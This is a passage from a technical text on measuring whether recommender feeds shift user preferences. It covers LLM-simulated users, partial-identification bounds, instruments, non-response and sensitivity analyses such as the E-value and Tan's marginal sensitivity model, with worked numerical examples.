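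Whether the two rates share an error depends on its source. A choice model that counts too many clicks as commitment will probably inflate both rates. But a model with few examples of either feed may pull both estimates towards an average, making the policy's rate too low and the baseline's too high. For one policy in the simulations of Carroll and colleagues, the model overestimated the items' value under natural preferences and underestimated engagement, so the two errors added up. Although this is only one policy in one simulated world, it is a reason to justify the 11-to-23 range before relying on it.

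### When a language model plays the user

Developers increasingly test chatbots on users simulated by a large language model (LLM), the same kind of AI system that powers the chatbots. This seems to solve the baseline problem, because the same simulated user can talk to two versions of a chatbot.

But the simulated person may change with the intervention. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain that a prompt specifies only a few traits, such as age and sex, and the LLM infers the rest from everything in its context, including the intervention. Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the LLM may respond as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks more generally, it may respond as a less active man would. If the less active man reports higher satisfaction, his coach may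 be better or he may be easier to please.

Let L be the specified traits, X the user's full set of traits, and Y the response. A randomised experiment on real people estimates

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | a, X] × P(X | L)

where the sum runs over all possible X and the population P(X | L) is the same for every intervention a. The LLM instead produces

E[Y | a, L] = Σ E[Y | a, X] × P(X | a, L)

so the population changes with the intervention. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift* and conclude that such an experiment is really an observational study.

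User drift is a different kind of error from a wrong transition rate. The simulation lemma compares two rules applied to the same starting population, whereas user drift changes who is in the population. Suppose a one-sided feed has no effect on anyone, but the LLM treats it as a sign that the user is a partisan, who becomes committed at a rate of 0.05, and treats a mixed feed as a sign of a casual reader, whose rate is 0.03. The simulation will then show a shift of 16 points after 20 steps. Every transition rate is correct for the person being simulated, and adding more simulated users will not reduce the error. The error also does not cancel when the two feeds are compared, because the LLM simulates different people under each feed.

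To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the intervention should not change, such as race or citizenship, and measure the total variation distance between the answers under the two interventions. They tested several models on political survey questions that followed a leading statement, and on conversations with an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. For most models, they usually ran 30 trials with each of 100 personas. Most models showed substantial drift. In the conversations about films, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little, which the researchers link to a weaker ability to infer unstated context. If that is right, more capable models could drift more.

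Some of the measured drift may be genuine persuasion. The control questions in the survey test included political ideology and answers to other political questions, which a leading statement could also change in a real person. Questions about race and citizenship avoid this problem, but in the book test demographic answers barely differed for some models even while the estimated effect was still changing. The problem is worse for someone assessing preference shifts, because the intervention may change the preferences themselves, so they cannot serve as the control.

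The proposed remedy is to ask the simulated users about more of their traits, fix those traits in the prompt for both interventions, and run the experiment again. Questions closely related to the topic often reduced drift, and the estimated effects changed at first and then levelled off. Adding generic details such as income and education sometimes made drift worse. For one model, drift hardly changed.

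Comparisons with real people also show that LLMs can produce false differences between conditions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six LLMs simulate each person. Half of the participants saw each topic worded as its opposite. On universal basic income, people's support fell by 0.43 points under one wording and 0.36 under the other, on a five-point scale. In one Gemini model's simulations, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05, so the wording affected the simulated people much more than the real ones.

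The same experiment shows why the starting distribution matters. When the LLMs received people's actual initial views, five of the six had no detectable average bias, although individual predictions were typically off by 0.6 to 0.8 points. When they had to guess the initial views, all six failed. The LLMs also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation with many rounds may drift from realistic views even if it starts with real ones. They tested only one round, so the size of any drift is unknown.

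A model can give realistic answers under each condition and still get the difference between conditions wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small LLMs, all older than today's best, on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. The LLMs' errors were 1.07 times as large as those of simple regressions when predicting individual answers, but 2.10 times as large when estimating the effects of the messages. Choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 cases.

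Tests on practical tasks have found errors in simulated users that could also affect simulations of persuasion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people and found the simulators more uniform, more cooperative and less likely to push back when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM played the user. Some such errors might affect two chatbots similarly and partly cancel when the chatbots are compared, but favouritism towards one of them would not cancel. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested this kind of favouritism by making a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. The agents' scores and ranks changed, but none of three existing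 evaluation suites detected the favouritism.

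## What do the logs show if almost nothing is assumed?

Worst-case bounds allow the unobserved half of the comparison to take every possible value, instead of predicting it with a dynamics model. The analyst therefore needs no theory of how preferences change and no assumption about why a user saw one feed rather than the other. Molinari traces the systematic study of such bounds in microeconomics to papers that Manski published from 1989 onwards.

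In the example of the 10,000 users, 40% of the 5,000 on the one-sided feed ended the month committed, meaning that they held a strong preference, compared with 20% of the 5,000 on the mixed feed. The average effect on all 10,000 is the share who would be committed if everybody had seen the one-sided feed, minus the share if everybody had seen the mixed feed. For the one-sided feed, 2,000 of the users who saw it were committed, and anywhere from none to all 5,000 of the others could have been, so the share lies between 20% and 70%. By the same reasoning, the share for the mixed feed lies between 10% and 60%. The average effect therefore lies between 20 − 60 = −40 and 70 − 10 = +60 percentage points.

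More generally, suppose that a share s of users saw the one-sided feed, and that a share a of them and a share b of the others became committed. Then

sa − (1 − s)b − s ≤ average effect ≤ sa + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Because one outcome is missing for every user, the upper and lower bounds are always 100 points apart, whatever the sample size. Economists call such bounds *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data, so narrowing them requires another assumption.

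Without the log, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the log halves the range. But the remaining range always includes zero, so a log alone cannot show that a feed changed its users' preferences on average. The range for the effect on the 5,000 people who saw the one-sided feed also includes zero. The share q of them who would have become committed on the mixed feed could be anything from 0 to 100%, so that effect lies between −60 and +40 points.

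### Assumptions about direction

The range narrows if we assume that one-sided content never makes a user less committed, an assumption economists call monotone treatment response. The lower bound rises to 0 and the upper bound stays at 60. *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment* (Torgovitsky, 2019) also describes a weaker version, in which some people may move the other way as long as more people move in the assumed direction. In this example, the weaker version gives the same range.

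The assumption is fairly believable when the content introduces people to something they would otherwise rarely see, such as an unfamiliar sport. It fails for users who get bored of a one-sided feed or react against it, but would have become committed if they had seen a mixed one. A regulator asking whether the feed moved people towards commitment can't use the assumption, because it presupposes the direction of the effect. It can help only someone who already accepts the direction and wants to know the size.

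A second assumption, monotone treatment selection, is that the users who got the one-sided feed already leaned towards commitment, so they would have been at least as committed as the other group if both had seen the same feed, whichever feed it was. Under this assumption, q is at least 20%, and at most 40% of the users on the mixed feed would have been committed had they seen the one-sided one. The effect is therefore at most the raw difference of 20 points.

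This is plausible for a recommender that ranks items by predicted clicks, since the people predicted to click on one-sided items probably already like them. It is much less plausible if a campaign pays to reach undecided people. If the campaign picked users who were easy to persuade but would rarely have become committed on their own, q might be 10%, and the effect on those users would be 30 points.

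Some platforms might select in the opposite direction. For example, a diversity rule might give the mixed feed to users who seem to be drifting towards one side. The users left on the one-sided feed would then be less inclined towards that side, and the raw difference of 20 points would be the smallest possible effect. The table gives the range under each assumption, in percentage points.

| Assumption | Effect on all 10,000 users | Effect on the one-sided group |
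|---|---|---|
| None | −40 to 60 | −60 to 40 |
| One-sided content never reduces commitment | 0 to 60 | 0 to 40 |
| The one-sided group already leaned towards commitment | −40 to 20 | −60 to 20 |
| Both of the above | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| The one-sided group leaned away from commitment | 20 to 60 | 20 to 40 |

Whether 20 points is an upper or a lower bound on the feed's effect thus depends on the platform's targeting rule. The platform's engineers can look up the rule, but an outside analyst usually has to guess it.

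The two assumptions that give the range of 0 to 20 together imply that the one-sided group ends up at least as committed as the mixed group. A negative raw difference would therefore prove at least one of them false, but a positive difference does not confirm either. An analyst unwilling to assume any direction can instead assume a limit on the strength of the hidden cause.

### Using an instrument

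An *instrument* is something that changes which feed people see but doesn't affect their preferences in any other way. Suppose a coin toss decides each user's default feed, and 10% of the users assigned to each feed switch to the other. As before, 40% of the people who see the one-sided feed become committed, as do 20% of those who see the mixed one.

Among users whose default was the one-sided feed, 90% saw it, and 36% of the whole half saw it and became committed. The logs don't show how many of the 10% who switched away would have become committed if they had seen it, so the committed share would have been between 36% and 46% if everybody had seen the one-sided feed. By the same reasoning, the share would have been between 18% and 28% if everybody had seen the mixed feed, based on the other half. The coin toss makes the two halves comparable, so showing all users the one-sided feed instead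 of the mixed one would raise the committed share by between 8 and 28 percentage points.

This range excludes zero without any assumption about who switched or why, but it is narrow only because the coin toss strongly influenced what people saw. If 45% of each half had switched, the range would be 90 points wide. *Partial Identification of Policy-Relevant Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables via Optimal Transport* (2026) covers more general instruments and likewise fills in the lowest and highest possible outcomes wherever the instrument provides no information. An instrument is invalid if it affects preferences other than by changing what people see, for example if the new default came with extra notifications.

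One user's feed may be 30% one-sided and another's 70%. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) derives bounds for treatments like this, which vary in dose. It mainly assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in dose can change a person's response, and the chance of receiving that dose given the hidden cause, only by a limited amount. For a feed, this would rule out a tipping point at which slightly more one-sided content converts many people.

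### When the choice model misreads preferences

All these ranges take the shares of 40% and 20% as correct. In practice the analyst infers them from clicks with a choice model, which will put some people in the wrong category. If it misclassifies up to a share ε of each group, each true share is within ε of the measured one, and

true difference between the groups = 20 points ± 2ε

The worst case is when the errors in the two groups go in opposite directions. With ε at 10%, the model might count 500 uncommitted people on the one-sided feed as committed and miss 500 committed people on the mixed feed. Both true shares would then be 30%. An error rate of 10% is therefore enough to leave the sign of the difference unknown, even in a perfectly randomised experiment.

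Misclassification also widens the ranges that allow for hidden causes. If ε is 5%, the worst-case range for all users is −45 to 65 points instead of −40 to 60. Under the first two assumptions about direction, the range is 0 to 30 points instead of 0 to 20.

Errors distort the comparison less if they are equally common in both groups. Suppose that in each group the choice model counts a share f of the uncommitted users as committed and misses a share g of the committed ones. The measured difference is then 1 − f − g times the true difference. If f and g are both 5%, a measured difference of 20 points means a true difference of about 22. Such errors make the difference look smaller, but they reverse it only if f and g add up to more than 1.

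Errors are likely to differ between feeds because a choice model that does not fully correct for what each feed offered will count too many users on the one-sided feed as committed. If these are the only errors, the true difference lies between 20 − ε and 20 points, so it is positive as long as ε is below 20%. An analyst who knows which kind of error is likely can therefore tolerate about twice as much error as one who does not.

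### When people with strong opinions are likelier to answer

A platform could ask users what they want instead of inferring it from clicks, but many would not answer. If only half of each group responded, and the shares of 40% and 20% described only those who did, the true shares could be anywhere from 20% to 70% and from 10% to 60%. Even if the feeds had been assigned at random, the effect could be anywhere from −40 to 60 points. If they had not, it could be anywhere from −70 to 80 points. People who leave an experiment before it ends cause the same problem.

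Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, work out these bounds for ratings from 1 to M. The average is lowest if every missing rating is 1 and highest if every missing rating is M, so the width of the range is M − 1 times the share of people who did not respond. They then narrow the range with a measurement that exists for everybody. In their application, only some customers rate a customer-service chat, but the company has a transcript of every chat, which an LLM can score.

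The method requires only that, among people with the same true rating and recorded characteristics, the LLM's score is unrelated to whether they responded. The scores can be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues call a score that meets this requirement a weak shadow variable.

For example, suppose that opinions are weak, moderate or strong, and that an LLM flags some transcripts as opinionated. Among the users who responded, it flags 10% of those with weak opinions, 40% of those with moderate ones and 80% of those with strong ones. Under the assumption, the same rates apply to the users who did not respond. If the LLM flags 40% of that group, between 0 and 43% of them have strong opinions. The share is 0% if all of them have moderate opinions, and 43% if everyone without a strong opinion has a weak one. Without the flags, the share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

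With more levels and scores, a computer can find the extremes by linear programming, a standard method for making a sum as small or as large as possible under linear constraints. For each score f, the constraint is

P(no response, score f) = Σ P(response, score f, rating y) × w(y)

The sum runs over all ratings y, and w(y) is the unknown odds that a person with rating y does not respond. The program finds the lowest and highest average rating that non-negative values of w(y) can produce while satisfying every constraint.

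Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 Chinese chats from the retailer JD.com, all rated from 1 to 5 by human annotators. The LLM scores reduced the average width of the bounds from 2.05 points to 0.23. Scores from narrow yes-or-no questions about whether the chat had solved the problem worked best, reducing the width to 0.16. Describing the customer to the LLM could make its scores more informative about the rating, but also more likely to reflect the customer's willingness to respond, which would violate the assumption.

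The test is encouraging but somewhat artificial. LLMs playing invented customers decided who would leave a rating, so the test contains no real non-response. About 91% of the ratings were 3 or 4, and satisfaction with a chat is much simpler than a lasting preference. A chatbot company could have an LLM score how strongly users favour one side of an issue, but talkative users might reveal their opinions more clearly and also be more willing to answer a survey.

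The researchers provide a sensitivity parameter, ρ, for such violations. Among people with the same true rating, the odds of not responding can vary with the LLM's score by a factor of up to e^ρ in either direction. At ρ = 0, the original assumption holds exactly.

Sampling error in the ends of the range also needs special treatment. In one simulation, the ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave upper confidence limits that were correct 82% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Much smaller subsamples brought the figure close to 90%.

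In a study of induced shifts, the method can recover much of what the survey missed about the preferences users ended up with, but it provides no information about the preferences they would have had on the other feed.

### Did past choices change tastes or reveal them?

Logs that follow people over time raise a related problem that econometricians have studied for decades. A user who watched political videos last week is more likely than others to watch them this week. Watching may have strengthened the user's taste for politics (*state dependence*), or the user may have liked politics all along, so that the pattern reflects lasting differences between people (*heterogeneity*).

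Lasting differences between users can by themselves make past choices appear to strongly affect later ones. Suppose that half of all users pick a political video on 90% of days and the other half on 10%, regardless of what they picked the day before. Of the people who picked one yesterday, 82% will pick one today, compared with 18% of the others. The gap is 64 percentage points even though past choices have no effect. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) gives an example from a US employment survey, in which ignoring lasting differences between people roughly doubled the estimated effect of past employment.

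Torgovitsky asks how many people would be in a given state today only if they had been in it in the previous period. Nobody who switched can be one of them. Someone who picks politics today but did not yesterday didn't need yesterday's choice to pick it, and for someone who picked it yesterday but not today, yesterday's choice was not enough. Anywhere from none to all of the people who repeated their choice may be such cases, so the bounds are zero and the share who repeated, which is 82% in the example. The data alone can never rule out that past choices have no effect, or that they account for all the persistence.

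Longer records help if people's behaviour is stable. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues (2018), in *Average and Quantile Effects in Nonseparable Panel Models*, assume that each person's probability of choosing something, given the previous choice, stays the same over time. People whose record includes both kinds of previous choice then provide evidence about both. For the rest, the analyst again fills in 0 and 1, so

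width of the range = share of people whose previous choices were all the same

In the example, the range for the average effect is 82 points wide with two previous choices per person, 35 with ten and 4 with thirty. It narrows this fast because everyone in the example switches fairly often. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that it narrows much more slowly if some people are almost certain to repeat themselves, and never narrows to a single value if some people always make the same choice. In their simulations, stronger state dependence meant fewer switches and therefore a wider range. The logs would therefore be least informative if a feed locked people into one kind of content.

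They studied how having a young child affects whether women work, using real data on 1,587 married women. With only three periods observed, 49% of the women had either always or never had a young child at home, and the bounds on the effect were too wide to be informative, even with an added assumption about its direction.

Torgovitsky got a more useful answer about unemployment by adding assumptions. The data cover 3,435 American men with a high-school education, observed seven times at four-month intervals between 2011 and 2013. Without further assumptions, state dependence could explain anything from none to all of the persistence in unemployment from one observation to the next. The main added assumption was stationarity, meaning that the mix of ways people would respond to their past situation does not change over time. If the past had no effect, a stable mix would produce a stable employment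 rate, so changes in the rate are evidence of state dependence.

Under the stronger versions of this assumption, state dependence explained at least 34% to 41% of the persistence. The 95% confidence interval for the strongest version extended down to 15%, although simulations suggested that these intervals were wider than necessary. The lower bound remained substantial when Torgovitsky allowed the probabilities to change by 15% between any two periods. Three versions of a standard parametric model gave estimates of about 33%, below even the 34% lower bound, so a conventional single estimate may have understated the effect.

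The same data also contradicted assumptions that might have seemed harmless. Torgovitsky added the assumption that being employed never makes a man less likely to be employed four months later. No set of responses could then match the data exactly, and a formal test rejected the combination of this assumption and stationarity (p = 0.012). The data rejected the stability assumption of Chernozhukov and colleagues even more clearly. The assumption that one-sided content never reduces commitment could be wrong too, and the mistake would be much harder to detect from a single log of who saw which feed.

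Applying these methods to a recommender would raise two further problems. First, stationarity is doubtful on a platform that keeps retraining its recommender, and an election could also break it. Second, clicks affect later feeds. If the system responds to each political click by showing more politics, users may keep clicking on politics even though their tastes have not changed, and the log will appear to show state dependence. To separate this from a real change in preferences, an analyst would have to record which items the system offered at each step.

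Assuming a specific mathematical form for choices can narrow the range to a single value. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that if choices follow a logit model, four periods are enough to determine the average effect of a past choice. They place no restriction on how people's lasting tastes differ. But they assume a particular shape for the random errors, an assumption that Krause and Oosterhuis found hard to check from choices. They also assume that a past choice has the same effect on everyone on the model's internal scale.

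The second assumption is especially important. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that if the effect of an outside influence, such as having a young child, can vary freely between people, the logit form does not narrow the bounds at all. Some users of a feed are probably much easier to persuade than others, so a single estimate that depends on the effect being the same for everyone would be hard to defend.

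## How strong would a hidden cause have to be to overturn the finding?

The worst-case range for the two feeds, from −40 to 60 points, allows for a hidden cause of any strength. The range narrows if the analyst assumes a limit on that strength. The analyst can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be for the 20-point difference to stop being evidence of an induced shift.

### How a platform's own logs become confounded

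An analysis of a platform's logs is confounded when it leaves out some of the reasons the system chose what to show. Merkov and colleagues point out that leaving out a feature does no harm if the system never used it to make those choices, even if the feature affects what people click.

Platforms also create this problem by splitting a system into modules. Suppose one team predicts whether a user will click on an item, another predicts whether a click will lead to a purchase, and the system shows the item with the highest product of the two predictions. If each team picks its own features, a feature that only the purchase team uses will influence what people see but be missing from the click team's model, and vice versa. The purchase team has a good reason to use fewer features, because it can learn only from the few cases in which somebody clicked. Merkov and colleagues consider a similar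 split, between deciding whether to show a recommendation and deciding which one to show. They propose fitting one model with all the features and simplifying the policy afterwards.

Outside analysts often don't know which features the system used to choose items or how likely it was to choose each one, so they estimate the probabilities by counting how often each item appears in the logs. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the standard checks on the logs then pass whether or not there is a hidden cause. One check compares the assumed probabilities with the observed frequencies, which match because the analyst calculated the probabilities from those frequencies. Another tests whether the weights that correct for those probabilities average 1, which they also do automatically.

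In their example, an item of general appeal pleases 70% of all users, while a niche item pleases everyone in a minority and nobody else. Suppose the minority is 40% of users and the system picks the better item for each user 95% of the time. Then 93% of the people who saw the niche item liked it, so the analyst concludes that the niche item is better than the general one. But the niche item would please only 40% of users if everyone saw it. In a simulation with two million records, the analyst's estimate ranked the two items correctly only when the system's choices were close to random.

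### Cornfield's argument and the E-value

In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got lung cancer more often. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied the following year. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) calls their reply the first formal sensitivity analysis of an observational study. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For the predisposition alone to explain this, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, even if nobody without it ever got the disease. Few people thought a gene could be so closely tied to smoking.

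Hidden differences are sometimes strong enough to overturn a finding, however. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1990 review that found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. People who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, which could explain the earlier finding.

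For the two feeds, the ratio to explain is 40% / 20% = 2. To explain all of it, a hidden trait must be at least twice as common among users of the one-sided feed as among users of the mixed one, and it must at least double the chance of becoming committed. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls these two requirements the classical Cornfield inequalities.

Meeting both requirements is still not enough. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine them into one. Let A be the largest factor by which any level of the hidden cause is more common on the one-sided feed than on the mixed one. Let B be the largest factor by which the chance of commitment differs between levels of the hidden cause among users of the same feed. Then

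true ratio ≥ observed ratio / [AB / (A + B − 1)]

If A and B are both 2, the term in square brackets is 1.33, so the true ratio is at least 1.5 and the feed still had an effect. To bring the true ratio down to 1, a cause with A = 3 would need B to be at least 4, and one with A = 2.5 would need B to be at least 6. Setting A equal to B gives the quantity that VanderWeele and Ding named the *E-value* in 2017:

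E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 = 3.41

where RR is the observed ratio. For a hidden cause to account for the whole ratio of 2, at least one of A and B must be 3.41 or more. This holds for any number of hidden causes of any kind taken together. Ding and VanderWeele explain that their title refers to statements of this form. Anyone who goes on to claim that A and B are in fact below some value has made an assumption.

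A hidden cause with A and B both equal to the E-value of 3.41 can explain the ratio only in an extreme case. Every user of the one-sided feed would need to have the trait, compared with 29% of users of the mixed feed, and the commitment rate would have to be 40% with the trait and 12% without it. If half the users of the one-sided feed and 15% of users of the mixed feed had the trait, the same A and B would produce a ratio of only 1.63. The E-value is neither the probability that the finding is wrong nor an estimate of how much confounding there is.

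The E-value also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. If the analyst counts the users who stayed uncommitted, the same data give 60% against 80%, a ratio of 0.75. For ratios below 1 the formula uses the inverse, here 1.33, which gives an E-value of 2. Entering the odds ratio of 2.67 by mistake would give 4.78. Sampling error matters too. With 5,000 users in each group, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the original ratio is about 1.87, which has an E-value of 3.15. None of these figures accounts for the choice model's errors.

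Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a large E-value. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) collects 11 E-values, ranging from 1.32 to 4.25, from four published medical studies. Researchers studying smoking and lung scarring had E-values between 1.83 and 3.69 and thought confounding was not a very plausible explanation for their results. Researchers studying weight loss and back pain had values between 1.32 and 1.92 and called their results moderately robust. Of four language models that judged the result with an E-value of 3.69, two rated confounding an unlikely explanation and two rated it a possible one.

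An E-value does not depend on how thoroughly the researchers measured other causes. Two studies with the same adjusted ratio have the same E-value, even if one adjusted for thousands of features and the other only for age. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that this type of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes on the ratio scale and is inconvenient for average effects. A shift measured in percentage points needs a different sensitivity parameter.

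### Limiting the odds of exposure

Zhiqiang Tan's *marginal sensitivity model*, from 2006, limits how much a hidden factor can change a user's odds of seeing a particular feed. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let e(x) be the probability that a user with recorded data x sees the one-sided feed, and let e(x, u) be that probability once the hidden factor u is known too. The model assumes

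1/Γ ≤ [odds of e(x, u)] / [odds of e(x)] ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. In the example, everyone's recorded chance of the one-sided feed is 50%, so the odds are 1. With Γ = 2, the hidden factor can move the odds to between ½ and 2, a chance between 33% and 67%.

Under Paul Rosenbaum's older model, two users who look the same in the data may differ in their odds of seeing the one-sided feed by a factor of at most Γ_R. If the recorded odds are 1 and the two users' true odds are ½ and 2, each is within a factor of 2 of the recorded odds, but they differ from each other by a factor of 4. A proposition by Zhao and colleagues implies that a limit of k on Γ_R also limits Γ to k, while a limit of k on Γ limits Γ_R only to k². Zhao and colleagues write Λ for Tan's parameter (Γ here) and Γ for Rosenbaum's (Γ_R here). Rosenbaum's model suits studies that match similar people in pairs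 or groups, and its confidence intervals usually require the effect to be the same for everyone. Tan's model suits methods that reweight people, and it allows the effect to vary from person to person.

### Tan's model on the two feeds

To estimate what would have happened if all 10,000 users had seen the one-sided feed, the analyst has to rely on the 5,000 who did see it. Each of them counts once and also stands in for some of the 5,000 who saw the mixed feed. Without hidden confounding, each stands in for exactly one other person. Under Tan's model, each may stand in for anywhere between 1/Γ and Γ people. As a share of the whole population, each user's weight therefore lies between

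0.5 + 0.5/Γ and 0.5 + 0.5Γ

and the weights in each group must average 1, because 5,000 people are standing in for 5,000 others.

With Γ = 1.5, the weights lie between 0.83 and 1.25. Giving every committed user the smallest weight produces the lowest possible committed share under the one-sided feed, 40% × 0.83 = 33%. The uncommitted users then need an average weight of 1.11, which is within that range. Giving every committed user the largest weight produces the highest share, 40% × 1.25 = 50%. For the mixed feed, the same steps give 20% × 0.83 = 17% and 20% × 1.25 = 25%. The effect of the feed is at least 33 − 25 = 8 points and at most 50 − 17 = 33 points.

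With Γ = 2, the weights lie between 0.75 and 1.5. The lowest share under the one-sided feed is 40% × 0.75 = 30%, and the highest share under the mixed feed is 20% × 1.5 = 30%, so the effect could be zero. The highest share under the one-sided feed is 55%. It can't reach 40% × 1.5 = 60% because the weights must average 1, which would leave uncommitted users with an average weight of 0.67, below the minimum of 0.75. The lowest share under the mixed feed is 20% × 0.75 = 15%, so the effect is at most 40 percentage points.

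| Γ | Possible chance of seeing the one-sided feed | Committed if all saw the one-sided feed | Committed if all saw the mixed feed | Effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 37% to 44% | 18% to 22% | 15 to 26 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 33% to 50% | 17% to 25% | 8 to 33 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 30% to 55% | 15% to 30% | 0 to 40 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 27% to 60% | 13% to 40% | −13 to 47 |
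| No limit | 0% to 100% | 20% to 70% | 10% to 60% | −40 to 60 |

The *breakdown point* is the smallest value of a sensitivity parameter at which the conclusion no longer follows. Here it is Γ = 2. The effect on the 5,000 people who saw the one-sided feed has the same breakdown point. The share of them who would have become committed on the mixed feed, q, is unknown but can be at most 20% × Γ, so its upper limit is 30% at Γ = 1.5 and the full 40% at Γ = 2.

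If neither feed affected anyone, 3,000 people would have become committed whichever feed they saw. Of these, 2,000 saw the one-sided feed, which is odds of 2 to 1. Of the other 7,000 people, 3,000 saw it, which is odds of 3 to 4. The larger departure from the recorded odds of 1 is a factor of 2, so Γ is 2. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of 2.67, so Γ_R is 2.67. The same imaginary situation therefore has two breakdown points, and a report that gives only "gamma" is ambiguous.

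In that situation the hidden factor perfectly predicts who will become committed. Tan's model always allows for this, since it limits only the link between the hidden factor and the feed. The E-value also limits the link between the hidden factor and commitment, which is why its threshold is 3.41. A real signal, such as a pause over a headline, predicts commitment imperfectly, so it would have to affect the choice of feed by more than a factor of 2 to explain the whole difference. But a factor of 2 is not much for a recommender, which is built to show different things to different people.

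Real outcomes are often scores, and real exposure probabilities differ between users. Zhao and colleagues show that, even then, the extreme estimate gives one extreme weight to everyone whose score is above some cut-off and the other to everyone below it, so a computer only has to try each cut-off. To allow for sampling error, they repeat the calculation on many random resamples and take percentiles of the lower and upper ends. Their version rescales the weights afterwards instead of requiring them to average 1, which is more cautious. For the two feeds, it would give a range of −8 to 46 points at Γ = 2 and a breakdown point of 1.63.

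Rare exposures make the range much wider. If a user had a 10% chance of seeing an item, the usual correction counts that user 10 times, but with Γ = 2 the correct number could be from 5.5 to 19. In simulations with 200 people, Zhao and colleagues' intervals contained the true range less often than intended when some people's chance of being observed was close to zero. Recommender logs contain many items that the system almost never shows to certain users.

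### Comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a version for linear regression, published in 2020, that measures a hidden cause by how much variation it explains. It also works for outcomes such as a preference score. Let R²_D be the share of the variation in who saw which feed that the hidden cause explains, after accounting for the recorded data. Let R²_Y be the share of the variation in commitment that it explains, after accounting for the recorded data and the feed. The largest error it can cause is

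(s_Y / s_D) × √[R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)]

where s_Y and s_D are the standard deviations of commitment and feed that remain after the same adjustments. In the example these are 0.447 and 0.5. If the hidden cause explains 20% of the variation in both, the largest error is 0.894 × √(0.2 × 0.2 / 0.8) = 0.20, exactly the 20 points observed. Cinelli and Hazlett call this figure of 20% the *robustness value*. A hidden cause that completely determined commitment would need to explain only 4.8% of the variation in feeds.

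The main advantage of this scale is that it also applies to recorded features. Suppose that the user's past clicks on political items, the strongest predictor in the log, explain 5% of the variation in both feed and commitment. An equally strong hidden cause could account for at most 5 of the 20 points, and a hidden cause would have to explain four times as much to account for all 20. People who know the platform can then discuss whether the log could be missing something four times as important as past clicks.

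Such a benchmark can mislead if the log lacks the features that mattered most. For the Facebook ads that Gordon and colleagues studied, large errors remained even after adjustment for thousands of features, so comparing a hidden cause with the best recorded feature would probably have been too reassuring. The comparison is most convincing when an analyst knows which inputs the ranking system used and can confirm that the log contains the main ones.

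### Is the limit arbitrary?

The log can't show whether Γ is 1.5 or 2.5, so an analyst who reports the range for only one Γ can determine the verdict by choosing that value. Reporting the breakdown point avoids this choice, but someone still has to judge whether a hidden factor of that strength is plausible. The usual alternative, a single estimate, also assumes a value of Γ, namely 1, without stating it. An analyst who has to reach a verdict can at least set the limit on Γ, and record the reasons for it, before seeing the outcomes.

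A harder objection is that one Γ cannot fit everyone. *PUID* raises this objection for recommenders and proposes estimating a separate Γ for each user-item pair. It assumes that hidden features affect exposure in proportion to recorded features of the same kind. It then calculates Γ as a weighted sum of how much the recorded user and item features reduce uncertainty about whether the user and item interacted.

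This formula seems to do the opposite of what they intend. They argue that hidden confounding is weaker where the recorded features already predict exposure well, but the calculated Γ rises as those features predict better. The formula also allows Γ to fall below 1, where the lower and upper limits would swap places. Their evidence for proportionality is that the ratios between recorded and hidden contributions were positive in all 16 settings tested. But extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so we would expect positive ratios even without proportionality. The ratios for user features also varied widely, from 0.12 to 33. The method improved recommendations on several datasets, but that doesn't show that its limits contain the true confounding.

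A simpler response is to set a different limit for each of a few groups and justify each one. Suppose half the users have detailed records and half have sparse ones, with shares of 40% and 20% in both halves. With Γ = 1.2 for the first half and Γ = 3 for the second, the average effect lies between 1 and 36 points, close to the 0 to 40 that a single Γ of 2 gives. But the effect on users with detailed records lies between 15 and 26 points, while the effect on the others lies between −13 and 47. The evidence therefore supports a shift among users with detailed records, which would not have been visible with a single Γ.

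### Influence or similarity: votes in the US House

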